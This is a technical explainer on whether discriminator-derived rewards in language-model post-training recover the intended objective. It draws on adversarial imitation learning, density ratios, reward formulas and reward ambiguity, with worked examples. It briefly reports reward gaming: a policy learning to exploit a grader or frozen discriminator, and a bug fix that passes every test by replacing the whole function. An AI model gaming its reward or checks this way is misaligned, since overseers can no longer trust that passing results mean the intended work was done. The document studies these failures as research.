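# Whether discriminator-derived rewards recover intended objectives in language model post-training

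## What is a discriminator-derived reward, and what would count as recovering the intended objective?

A discriminator-derived reward is a training signal for a language model, computed from a second model's estimate of where a text came from. Designers train this second model, the discriminator, to distinguish example responses written by people or a stronger language model from the first model's own output. Reinforcement learning then pushes the first model towards responses that the discriminator scores as likely examples. This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down what makes a response good. But the discriminator can rely on any difference between the two sets of text, and the easiest difference to find may have little to do with why anyone valued the examples.

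### Post-training and the missing reward

After a language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, developers optimise it for particular capabilities, such as conversation or mathematics, in a stage called post-training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) frames this stage as a decision problem. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the dynamics (the rule that gives the next state) append that token to the text. The model is the policy π(y|x), which assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. This setup has everything a reinforcement learning problem needs except the reward, because a paragraph, unlike a game, doesn't come with a score.

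Developers often have demonstrations, which are example responses sampled from some distribution ρ(y|x). The simplest way to use them is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the policy π to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, token by token, by maximising the average of log π(y|x) over demonstrations y from ρ.

SFT has two weaknesses that matter here. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own text, including its mistakes. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives this mismatch as a reason to train on the model's own samples instead. SFT also produces only a policy. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) points out that this leaves no explicit objective to inspect, use to choose between two responses, or optimise further.

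In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual algorithm is now GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to the same prompt and converts each reward r into an advantage, (r − group mean) / group standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers it for those with negative advantages. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting far from its starting point.

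Some tasks are easy to score with a verifier, a program or rule that checks whether a response is correct, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code against unit tests. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and the two that pass earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

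Even a good verifier doesn't check everything that matters. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, give the example of a bug fix that passes every test by replacing the whole function with code the programmer no longer recognises. Many other tasks have no verifier at all. Cai and colleagues list analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, add experimental protocols and literature reviews, whose quality an expert may recognise at a glance but be unable to express as a scoring rule.

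Developers can also fill the gap by paying people to compare pairs of responses and training a reward model on the verdicts, but this is slow and expensive. They can prompt a fixed language model to grade against a rubric, but good rubrics take expertise to write, and a policy under training can learn to exploit the grader. Demonstrations are often already available. Cai and colleagues mention highly upvoted answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Robotics researchers Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues made the same case earlier in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), observing that designing a correct reward is often tedious or impossible, while demonstrating correct behaviour is easy and cheap.

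### One round of the adversarial loop

The method of Bou and colleagues is about as plain as these systems get. It uses reference answers and no verifier. One round goes like this:

1. Take a batch of prompts, each with a reference answer. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, first some reasoning and then a final answer.
2. Train the discriminator on the reference answers and the policy's final answers, with the source of each as its label. Its output D(x,y) is the estimated probability that answer y to prompt x is a reference. Training maximises the average of log D(x,y) over references plus the average of log(1 − D(x,y)) over policy answers.
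3. Give each policy response the reward D(x,y), or zero if it breaks the required format.
4. Update the policy with GRPO on these rewards, and start again with fresh samples.

The discriminator receives only the prompt and the final answer, not the policy's reasoning. The references contain no reasoning, so including it would let the discriminator identify the policy's outputs from its presence alone.

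To illustrate the third and fourth steps, suppose the policy gives four answers to one prompt and the discriminator scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. All four look more like policy output than like references, but GRPO only compares the scores with each other. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation about 0.07, so the last answer gets an advantage of +1.4 and the first gets −1.4. The training signal therefore comes from differences among the policy's own answers to the same prompt, even though the discriminator was trained to separate those answers from references. No step marks an answer right or wrong, so correctness earns a reward only to the extent that it helps to tell references from samples.

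Researchers vary nearly every part of this training loop. Some update the policy before the discriminator. Damani and colleagues multiply the discriminator's score by a verifier's verdict, so an incorrect answer gets no reward however human it looks. Cai and colleagues use one language model as both policy and discriminator, and have the discriminator compare a demonstration with a policy answer, with a tie allowed. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) changes the labels. It counts a policy response as a positive example if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and it adds corrupted expert reasoning to the negatives, because a plain expert-against-policy split encourages the discriminator to pick up style. The reward is still learned from demonstrations, but the agreement check adds some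 information about correctness that the plain loop lacks.

The conversion from score to reward varies too. Common choices are D itself, log D, −log(1 − D), and the difference log D − log(1 − D). All of them increase with D, so they rank responses in the same order, but the gaps between rewards differ. The choice can also bias an agent towards longer or shorter episodes. Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents on simulated control tasks, noted that −log(1 − D) is always positive, so an agent that receives it at every time step gains by prolonging the episode, whatever the expert did. log D is always negative, so it favours short episodes. This bias should disappear when each response receives a single reward, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, but a reward for each token could bring it back.

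Whether to keep training the discriminator is probably the most consequential choice. A frozen discriminator stays fixed while the policy trains, and a co-trained one learns from the policy's new outputs. The argument for co-training is that the policy soon stops producing the cues that first identified its outputs, but a frozen discriminator keeps basing the reward on them. However, if a co-trained discriminator improves too fast, it may leave the policy with little useful signal, so Bou and colleagues skip discriminator updates while its accuracy is above a threshold. If it can no longer recognise the policy's outputs at all, it can only guess, and Cai and colleagues found that the resulting noise destabilised training. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines whether to train the discriminator on current policy outputs or a stock of old ones,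 a choice on which the reward explicitly depends.

### Where the idea comes from

This loop combines two lines of research. The older one is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng posed as a problem around 2000. IRL infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that maximises a given reward. The problem is ill-defined because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Many IRL algorithms also needed a lot of computation, since they had to solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjusted the inferred reward.

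The other line began with *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which trained a generator to produce realistic data, such as images, by pitting it against a discriminator. The paper compared the two to counterfeiters and police. The idealised version of this game has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input.

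Ho and Ermon (2016) combined the two in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They questioned the need to learn a reward first if the aim is to act like the expert. Their algorithm, GAIL, alternates between training a discriminator on expert and policy behaviour and using its output to improve the policy. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behavioural cloning, the control-task counterpart of SFT, never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. However, GAIL was designed to recover a policy, and the discriminator was only a means of training it.

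In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) set out to learn a reward because a reward can train a new policy when circumstances change. They noted that GAIL's discriminator can't serve this purpose, since at the optimum it outputs 0.5 for every state and action. Their method, AIRL, builds the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator's formula so that the remaining, learned part can serve as a reward. They proved that this reward recovers the true one up to a constant under restrictive conditions.

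Adversarial training is harder for text than for images, because an image generator can receive gradients directly from the discriminator, while sampling discrete tokens blocks them. SeqGAN (2017) avoided this problem by using the discriminator's output as a reinforcement learning reward, but this made the updates very noisy. Researchers later found that many such systems performed worse than models with ordinary likelihood training, once they tuned how randomly the likelihood-trained models sampled. Wu, Li and Yu (2020) suspected that weak discriminators were the cause, so in *TextGAIL* they built theirs on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with 125 million parameters, and used the similarly small GPT-2 as the policy. Human raters preferred the result to a fine-tuned GPT-2 on two tasks with prompts and showed no significant preference on two without.

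Researchers returned to discriminator-derived rewards for large models in late 2025. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used them in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* to train small models on the responses of GPT-5-Chat, a commercial model that provides text but not probabilities. Fanconi, Cai and their respective colleagues applied the idea to reasoning that same autumn, and Damani, Wiliński, Bou and their respective colleagues followed in 2026. Wu and colleagues had measured the quality and diversity of text, whereas several of the newer groups ask whether a discriminator can teach a model to get the right answer. The difference in goals between GAIL and AIRL also remains unresolved among the newer groups. Some want a good policy and would discard the discriminator, while others want a reward they can keep.

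### Three tests of recovery

The intended objective is what the designers wanted the demonstrations to teach, such as correctness or helpfulness. Demonstrations also have other properties, such as typical length, formatting habits and favourite words. Such a property is a surface feature if it separates demonstrations from policy outputs but is not something the designers wanted to teach. Damani and colleagues warn that a discriminator working on raw text can rely on such features. Whether a property is a surface feature depends on what the designers wanted. For example, human bug fixes tend to change very little code. Damani and colleagues treat this habit as part of the objective, but it would be a surface feature for someone who only wanted working programs.

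If a policy copied ρ perfectly, the distinction wouldn't matter, because the policy would reproduce both the good and the incidental features of ρ. Real training doesn't copy ρ perfectly, and which features the policy learns depends on the reward. The claim that a reward has "recovered" the objective can mean at least three things, each of which needs its own test.

The behaviour test measures whether the trained policy does what the designers intended, using a measure independent of the discriminator, such as a verifier withheld from training or a comparison by human experts. Good behaviour is what most people ultimately care about, but it is indirect evidence about the reward, because it may come from earlier SFT, the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, or a verifier included in the reward.

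The ranking test checks whether, given two policy responses to the same prompt, the reward is higher for the one that better meets the intended objective. A discriminator can fail this test even if it reliably distinguishes demonstrations from policy outputs. For example, if every demonstration ended with a list of references and no policy output did, a discriminator could reach perfect accuracy using that cue alone, while its scores for policy outputs gave no indication of which was best. Wiliński and colleagues found a milder form of this gap. Their discriminator separated the two sources well but helped only modestly in picking the best of sixteen responses, though they suspect the sixteen were too similar for any reward to help much.

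The reuse test measures whether the reward still works outside the training run that produced it, when someone trains a new policy on it from scratch or applies it to other prompts, other models or another purpose, such as selecting responses. Training a new policy is a demanding test because optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever earns reward, including odd responses that were absent from the discriminator's training data.

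Fanconi and colleagues set similar requirements for a learned reward. It should provide a stable training signal, rank sampled responses, and locate the step where reasoning goes wrong. Their ranking requirement closely matches the ranking test. Their stability requirement is weaker than the behaviour test, because training can be stable and still produce the wrong behaviour. Locating faulty steps is one kind of reuse.

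A method can pass one test and fail another, as the idealised solution of the adversarial game shows. At that solution, the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the demonstrations, so the policy passes the behavioural test if the demonstrations were good. But the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so it cannot rank responses or be used to train another policy.

Fu and colleagues provide a less degenerate case. A point has to reach a goal in a small maze where a wall forces it to go round on the left. A reward learned from demonstrations that depends on both position and action may simply favour whatever the expert did at each position. That is good enough in this maze, because the expert's path leads to the goal. Fu and colleagues then moved the wall so that only the right-hand way was open, and trained a new policy on the old reward. The policy headed for the left-hand path,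 which was now blocked. The reward had passed the behaviour test without encoding anything equivalent to "reach the goal". When they restricted the reward to depend on position alone, new policies consistently found the way round.

In plain text generation, the environment's dynamics are fixed, since choosing a token always appends that token. But the policy does change, and that can be enough for the reward to fail. When Ye and colleagues froze a discriminator and trained a policy against it, the policy drifted within about 300 steps into responses of up to 1,300 tokens, far from anything the teacher model wrote.

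## What does the discriminator's score measure?

A discriminator's score compares how likely a response is among the demonstrations with how likely the policy is to write it. Training keeps changing the policy, so a frozen discriminator goes out of date.

### From a classifier to a density ratio

Take one prompt x and one response y. The demonstrations contain y with probability ρ(y|x), and the policy writes it with probability π(y|x). If the discriminator trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and policy outputs, then y contributes this to the quantity that training maximises:

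ρ log D + π log(1 − D)

A discriminator with unlimited capacity can choose D separately for every response. The derivative with respect to D is ρ/D − π/(1 − D), and setting it to zero gives the best choice:

D* = ρ / (ρ + π)

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the optimal discriminator's score, D* = ρ/(ρ + π), for their original adversarial game, and Damani and colleagues repeat the proof for text. Here ρ and π are a response's probabilities under the demonstrations and the policy. A response that is twice as likely under the demonstrations gets D* = 2/3, whether the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1 or two in a billion and one in a billion. The odds D*/(1 − D*) equal the density ratio ρ/π, and their logarithm is the logit, log ρ − log π. A neural classifier normally computes a logit before converting it to a probability, so training a discriminator also produces an estimate of the log density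 ratio.

Arenz and Neumann (2020) explain in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* that when the two classes are unequal in size, the logit gains a constant equal to the log of the ratio of demonstrations to policy outputs. Using eight policy samples per reference would therefore lower every logit by log 8, or about 2.08. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which would remove this shift if the reward were the logit. It would not fully remove the effect on D, because D is a nonlinear function of the logit. Damani and colleagues avoid the problem by picking one policy sample at random from each group.

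Real discriminators only approximate D* because they almost never receive the same long response twice and have to estimate the ratio from features that recur across responses. Arenz and Neumann point out that this is hard in high-dimensional problems, especially for behaviour that neither the expert nor the current policy produces.

The ratio also covers only the discriminator's input. In their story-writing experiment, Damani and colleagues give the discriminator a short description of each story's plot, style and tone instead of the story itself. If z is the description, the ideal score becomes ρ(z|x)/(ρ(z|x) + π(z|x)), so two stories with the same description get the same score. Bou and colleagues hide the policy's reasoning from the discriminator, which makes the score a ratio for final answers alone.

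### Three answers to one question

Neither ρ nor π refers to quality, so a response scores well only by being more common among the demonstrations than among the policy's outputs. Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, with these probabilities:

| Response | Demonstrations, ρ | Policy, π | ρ/π | D* | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polished | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
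| Correct and terse | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.11 | −2.08 |
| Wrong and polished | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.38 | −0.47 |

The demonstrators are right 75% of the time and the policy 60%. Even though this discriminator is perfect, it scores the wrong polished answer above the correct terse one. The policy writes terse answers eight times as often as the demonstrators do, so terseness is strong evidence that the policy wrote the text. Being wrong is weaker evidence, because the policy is wrong only 1.6 times as often as the demonstrators.

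This ordering affects the first training update. Across a large group of samples, the average logit is −0.77. The wrong polished answer is above that average, so GRPO gives it an advantage of about +0.24, while the correct terse answer gets −1.06. The update therefore makes polished wrong answers more likely, even though the policy already produces more of them than the demonstrators do.

Later updates correct this if the discriminator keeps tracking the policy as it changes. As terse answers become rarer, the average logit rises and the wrong polished answer falls below it. If training succeeds, it ends with π equal to ρ, and correctness has risen from 60% to 75%. Every ratio is then 1, every D* is 1/2, and all responses earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and correctness stops improving. A verifier would still favour correct answers over the remaining 25% of mistakes, but the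 discriminator does not, because the demonstrators make those mistakes at the same rate.

In practice, the rewards near this point would differ slightly because of estimation error. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it can turn these meaningless differences into full-sized advantages. This may partly explain why Cai and colleagues saw training destabilise when their discriminator could only guess. Damani and colleagues leave out the division, which should reduce the problem.

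The same numbers show how much a response's score can change while the response stays the same. Suppose a few large updates overshoot and move the policy to (0.60, 0.03, 0.37). The correct terse answer is now rarer in the policy's output than among the demonstrations, so its logit rises from −2.08, the lowest of the three, to +0.51, the highest. A discriminator's score is therefore better read as a sign of whether the policy should produce a response more often than as a measure of how good the response is.

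### Separating the demonstrator from the policy

GAIL's discriminator is an ordinary classifier that can output any D for any input. Its labels are reversed, so D is high for the policy's behaviour and the policy minimises log D. Swapping the labels to match the formulas above gives the reward −log(1 − D). Ho and Ermon showed that the best achievable classification loss equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. This suited their aim of matching the expert. But the classifier's single output combines ρ and π, so it does not represent the expert's behaviour separately.

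Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, separated the two. If designers can calculate π, they can put it into the formula and leave the network to learn the rest:

D = exp f / (exp f + π)

Setting this equal to ρ/(ρ + π) gives exp f = ρ, so the optimum is f = log ρ, the demonstrator's log-probability, which does not depend on the policy. Finn and colleagues suggested that this independence might make training considerably more stable. The method suits language models in one respect, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities.

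AIRL applies this structured discriminator to single actions instead of whole sequences. For text, f would then estimate the demonstrator's log-probability for the next token. Fu and colleagues reward the policy with log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π. At the optimum, this is log ρ − log π, the same logit as before, and it is still zero when the policy matches the demonstrations. The change therefore makes less difference during training than it seems to, but f can be saved and used elsewhere.

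In the three-answer example, f is −0.36 for the correct polished answer, −3.00 for the correct terse one and −1.39 for the wrong polished one. Because π has been removed, these values don't change with the policy. They still don't measure correctness, since the wrong polished answer scores higher than the correct terse one.

Whether log ρ is the intended reward depends on how the demonstrators choose their responses. Finn and colleagues work within maximum entropy IRL, which assumes that demonstrators choose responses with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward. With a scale β for how loosely they follow the reward r, the assumption is

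ρ(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log ρ = r/β − log Z(x). So f equals the intended reward up to an unknown scale and a constant for each prompt, neither of which affects the ranking of responses to the same prompt.

The assumption allows for mistakes, provided that they become exponentially rarer the more reward they lose. In the example, the wrong polished answer is five times as common as the correct terse one, so with β = 1 the assumption implies that the demonstrators value it more by log 5, or about 1.6. They may like polish that much, but people who cared only about correctness, always wrote in the same polished style and sometimes made mistakes would produce similar data. Using the formula, we would then mistake their habits and errors for preferences. If demonstrators are not near-optimal in this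 particular way, log ρ no longer corresponds to the reward.

The policy's behaviour also depends on how a designer uses f. A new policy that maximises f plus an equally weighted entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, reproduces ρ and is right 75% of the time. Halving the weight of the bonus makes the policy's probabilities proportional to ρ², and correctness rises to about 89%. With no bonus, the policy always gives the most common demonstration, which happens to be correct here. This sharpening could make a policy more accurate than its demonstrators, but only where their most frequent answer is good. If most of them shared a misconception, it would make the policy worse.

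One objection to learning log ρ with a discriminator is that SFT already estimates it without one. Finn and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer it for models too limited to represent all of ρ. Likelihood training makes such a model cover every kind of demonstration, even if it then puts much of its probability on text between those kinds that no demonstrator would write. An adversarially trained policy tends to reproduce fewer kinds of demonstration more faithfully, so its output is less diverse. A scoring function may also be easier to learn than a generator of the same quality. These are reasons to expect a better policy, but log ρ may still be the wrong target.

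The structured discriminator has also had practical trouble. Fu and colleagues implemented Finn's version, which scores whole sequences of behaviour at once, and compared it with GAIL and AIRL on four simulated control tasks. It worked only on the simplest, balancing a pendulum. On Half-Cheetah, a running task, it scored −671, against 1,643 for GAIL and 1,840 for AIRL. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator trained on whole sequences easily overfits and gives the policy a poor signal. The same problem could arise with text, where a complete response usually gets a single score, though pretrained discriminators may overfit less than the small networks used in 2017.

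Fu and colleagues justified AIRL by showing that its discriminator follows the same gradient as maximum entropy IRL. Arenz and Neumann also showed that the two gradients are equal only when the policy matches the expert perfectly. They offered a different justification for AIRL, which helps clarify what a fixed discriminator can do.

If a discriminator is trained against an old policy π_old and then held fixed, a new policy π that simply maximises its logit, log(ρ/π_old), should always give the one response with the highest ratio, and so overshoot ρ. A penalty for moving away from π_old, equal to the average of log(π/π_old) over the new policy's outputs, corrects this. When it is subtracted, the π_old terms cancel, leaving the average of log(ρ/π), which is highest when π equals ρ. Even a large update then aims for ρ.

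The guarantee holds only if the discriminator is perfect and the penalty has a weight of exactly 1. Language-model training usually meets neither condition. The weight is 0.04 in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of GRPO training on mathematics and code, and 0.001 in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. In both, the penalty is for distance from a fixed reference model rather than from the latest policy. Preventing an overshoot therefore depends mostly on retraining the discriminator regularly. Retraining also matters because a policy may learn to exploit a frozen discriminator's errors.

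### D, log D or the logit

The common formulas for turning D into a reward differ only in how they space the three answers, but GRPO's advantages depend on that spacing:

| Reward | Correct, polished | Correct, terse | Wrong, polished | Advantage of the wrong, polished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.38 | +0.13 |
| log D | −0.25 | −2.20 | −0.96 | +0.46 |
| log D − log(1 − D), the logit | 1.25 | −2.08 | −0.47 | +0.24 |
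| −log(1 − D) | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0.49 | −0.11 |

log D exaggerates differences among responses that the policy overproduces. The very low score of the terse answer drags down the average and makes the polished mistake look good. −log(1 − D) compresses the bottom of the scale and stretches the top, so the mistake falls just below average. The discriminator is identical in all four rows, yet the choice of formula decides whether the first update favours or discourages a wrong answer.

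Damani and colleagues worked out what the policy maximises under each choice, assuming an ideal discriminator. With the logit, the average reward is −KL(π‖ρ), where KL(π‖ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/ρ) over the policy's outputs. With D itself, the average reward is the sum of πρ/(ρ + π) over all responses, which equals

1/2 − Δ/4, where Δ is the sum of (ρ − π)²/(ρ + π)

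Δ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is zero when the distributions match and 2 when they have no responses in common. Maximising the average of D minimises Δ. In the three-answer example, Δ is about 0.58 and the average of D is about 0.35. The average would rise to 0.5 if the distributions matched.

These results assume that the discriminator readjusts whenever the policy changes. An actual policy update holds the discriminator fixed, and can therefore reduce a different divergence. Let m be the average of ρ and π. An update on D reduces KL(ρ‖m) rather than Δ. This is one of the two terms in the Jensen–Shannon divergence as Ho and Ermon define it. An update on −log(1 − D) reduces the whole divergence, as GAIL's theory requires, although Damani and colleagues list only one term for that reward. For the logit, the divergence is the same whether the discriminator is fixed or readjusts.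 All of these divergences reach zero only at π = ρ, so the choice of reward doesn't change the ideal result, but it does affect how the policy approaches ρ and where it ends up if it can't reach ρ.

Damani and colleagues prefer D because their verifier sets the reward of every wrong response to 0. If the reward were the logit, the correct terse answer would earn −2.08 and the wrong polished one 0, so the policy would earn more for the wrong answer. With D, the correct answer earns 0.11 and the wrong one 0. D is also bounded, whereas the logit of a rare response can become arbitrarily large or small and make the updates noisy. Of the four transformations they compared, only D was both positive and bounded. All their experiments use D, so the case for it over the others is theoretical.

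In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) compared rewards experimentally on video games and simulated robots. They had a language model propose about 200 formulas for turning the log density ratio into a reward, and trained agents on each. The best formula was an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, equal to D multiplied by a steeper version of D. On the game used for the search, it brought the agent's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL's reward did. It also did best overall on other games and robot tasks, though AIRL's logit had a slightly higher median on the robots.

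Chirra and colleagues attribute this to the rewards the formulas assign to poor behaviour. Nearly random actions had log ratios of around −2, where GAIL's reward was still clearly positive but the new curve was almost flat and close to zero. For mediocre actions, with log ratios between −1 and 0, the new curve rose enough to distinguish better actions from worse ones. When they tested D on its own, it did worse than both the full formula and the steeper curve on its own.

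Only part of this is likely to carry over to language models. Chirra and colleagues suggest that the logit and log D did badly in the games because of the bias towards short episodes. GRPO cancels that bias when each response gets a single reward. But it keeps the relative spacing of rewards, so the finding that a reward should separate mediocre responses more sharply than hopeless ones could still apply. The advantage over GAIL also depended on the training set-up, since GAIL's reward scored slightly higher when the discriminator was not regularised.

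### The choice of negatives

So far π has stood for both the policy in training and the source of the discriminator's negative examples. These need not be the same. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues prove a more general result for discriminators that learn from pairs, where training pushes the score of a teacher's response above that of a negative response to the same prompt. If the negatives come from any distribution q, the best score is

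log(ρ/q) + c(x)

where c(x) is a constant for each prompt. The constant is arbitrary because training on pairs depends only on differences between scores, and GRPO removes it anyway. The choice of q, however, changes the reward itself.

An example with two kinds of response, A and B, shows how the choice of negatives affects the score. The teacher produces A 80% of the time, and the current policy produces it 20% of the time. If all the negatives come from the current policy, the score gap between A and B is log 16, or 2.77. Suppose instead that half the negatives come from a pool of earlier outputs in which A and B were equally common. The negatives are then 35% A and 65% B, and the gap shrinks to 2.01. The pool makes the reward less sensitive to what may have been a temporary dip in A. With only two kinds of response, GRPO would cancel this change, because dividing by the standard deviation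 rescales any gap to the same size. With three or more, pooling can change the relative sizes of the gaps and even the order of the scores.

Old negatives can push the policy in the wrong direction, as the three-answer example shows. After the overshoot to (0.60, 0.03, 0.37), the policy wrote too few terse answers, and fresh negatives gave them a logit of +0.51, which would make them more frequent again. If half the negatives still came from the original policy, the logit would be −1.46 and training would make terse answers even rarer. For the same reason, a pooled reward isn't constant when the policy first matches the demonstrations, and it keeps pushing the policy away from its earlier outputs. Ma and colleagues prove that pooling gives a more accurate reward if it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds, but they assume this condition holds. Their pool covers only about the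 last 16 training steps, so the bias should fade once the policy settles.

They tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 192,000 responses from GPT-5 Chat. One version of each model used only current negatives, as in the method of Ye and colleagues, and the other took half of each discriminator batch from the pool. Batch size and number of updates were the same for both. Three language models graded both versions' answers to four sets of chat prompts, on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. Pooling raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the model and the grader. The largest gain took Llama from 43.1 to 45.1.

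The gain appeared in all 24 combinations of model, grader and prompt set, though these share prompts and so aren't independent. It is also sizeable compared with the gain from adversarial training without the pool, which improved Qwen's grade under one grader by only 0.6 points over the untrained model. The grades measure how highly a language model rates a chat response, so they can't show whether pooling brings the reward closer to correctness.

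Ma and colleagues also checked whether the pool had changed the reward in a way that would affect GRPO's updates. They used the two final discriminators to score the same eight responses to each of 128 prompts. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.80, so the rankings were similar but not identical. The comparison covered only one pair of discriminators and doesn't establish that the differences in ranking caused the better grades.

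Designers can choose the negatives deliberately. Damani and colleagues take their discriminator's negatives only from policy outputs that pass the verifier, so it compares demonstrations with correct answers, and the verifier handles errors. Fanconi and colleagues do nearly the opposite by adding corrupted expert reasoning to the negatives. In the three-answer example, drawing 70% of the negatives from known wrong, polished answers and the rest from the original policy would give the correct terse answer a logit of −0.88 and the wrong polished one −1.19. The correct answer now ranks higher, but this method requires knowing in advance which answers are wrong.

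## How many different objectives fit the same demonstrations?

Infinitely many objectives fit the same demonstrations, even if the learner knows the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. The proofs of this concern sequential decision problems such as mazes and robot control, where an agent can collect a reward at every step. Later rewards count for less because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. Much of the ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, but it can be disastrous when someone reuses the reward in a different environment.

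### Rewards that any behaviour would satisfy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, the demonstrator's action must lead to next states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those after any other action. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does, so only the value of what follows affects the comparison. The lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Oh, derive this condition.

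Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, meets the condition, because all states are then equally valuable and every policy is optimal. These degenerate solutions would fit any other behaviour as well as they fit the demonstrations. The condition is also a set of linear inequalities, so adding two solutions, or multiplying one by a positive number, always gives another solution.

A learner can usually rule out constant rewards by assuming more about the demonstrator. Maximum entropy IRL assumes that demonstrators value varied behaviour as well as reward, which gives each reward exactly one optimal policy. For a constant reward, that policy picks actions uniformly at random, so any consistent preference in the demonstrations is evidence against it.

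Plenty of ambiguity remains. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that shows how much. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state s. Exactly one reward makes this policy optimal and gives each state its chosen value:

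r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the next state)

Here λ is the weight on varied behaviour. The demonstrations fix the first term but leave every v(s) free, so a problem with 16 states has 16 free numbers.

### Moving reward from one step to another

The freedom to choose v is known as potential shaping. Pick any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and change the reward to

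r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. The agent collects the potential of each state on entering it and pays it back on leaving. Over a long path everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no action can affect. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes the optimal policy. They also proved that no other addition to the reward is guaranteed to be safe if the dynamics are unknown.

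Fu and colleagues give an example with three states and no discounting (γ = 1). From state S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. From A or B, the agent can only go back to S. The potential is 1 at A, −1 at B and 0 at S.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| At S, choose a | 0 | +1 |
| At S, choose b | 0 | −1 |
| At A, return to S | +1 | 0 |
| At B, return to S | −1 | 0 |

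Ten round trips through A earn 10 under either reward, and ten through B lose 10, so a demonstrator who always chooses a is optimal under both. Suppose the routes are then swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. b is now the better choice under the true reward, but the shaped reward still gives +1 for a, because it attaches the value of being at A to the action that used to lead there. Over ten trips, a policy trained on the shaped reward would earn 10 under that reward but lose 10 under the true one.

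### When a learner can recover the true reward

Fu and colleagues address this in AIRL by making the learned reward depend only on the state, so that it can't encode a preference for an action. A separate part of the network learns the shaping term. They call a reward disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set, and they prove two theorems about such rewards.

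The first theorem has three conditions: the true reward depends only on the state, the learner has found a state-only reward that explains a maximum entropy demonstrator's policy, and the dynamics are "decomposable". If they hold, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, so it gives the right policy under all dynamics.

Decomposability is a condition on which states can follow which. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition holds if every state is linked to every other. In the proof, the learned reward can differ from the true one only by a shaping term γf(s′) − f(s). Since neither reward depends on the action, f must have the same value at all the states that could follow s. If all states are linked, f is the same everywhere, so the shaping term is a constant.

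The three-state example doesn't meet this condition. S leads to both A and B, which links them, but no state leads to both S and A, so S isn't linked to the others. Consider a state-only reward of −2 at S, 3 at A and 1 at B. A round trip through A still earns 1 and a trip through B still loses 1, so this reward also fits the demonstrations. But if a new environment let the agent stay at B, staying would earn 1 per step, while trips through A would average 0.5. The agent would therefore stay at B, the one state that the demonstrator avoided. If the demonstrator had been able to stay at S, all three states would have been linked, and how often it stayed would have ruled this reward out.

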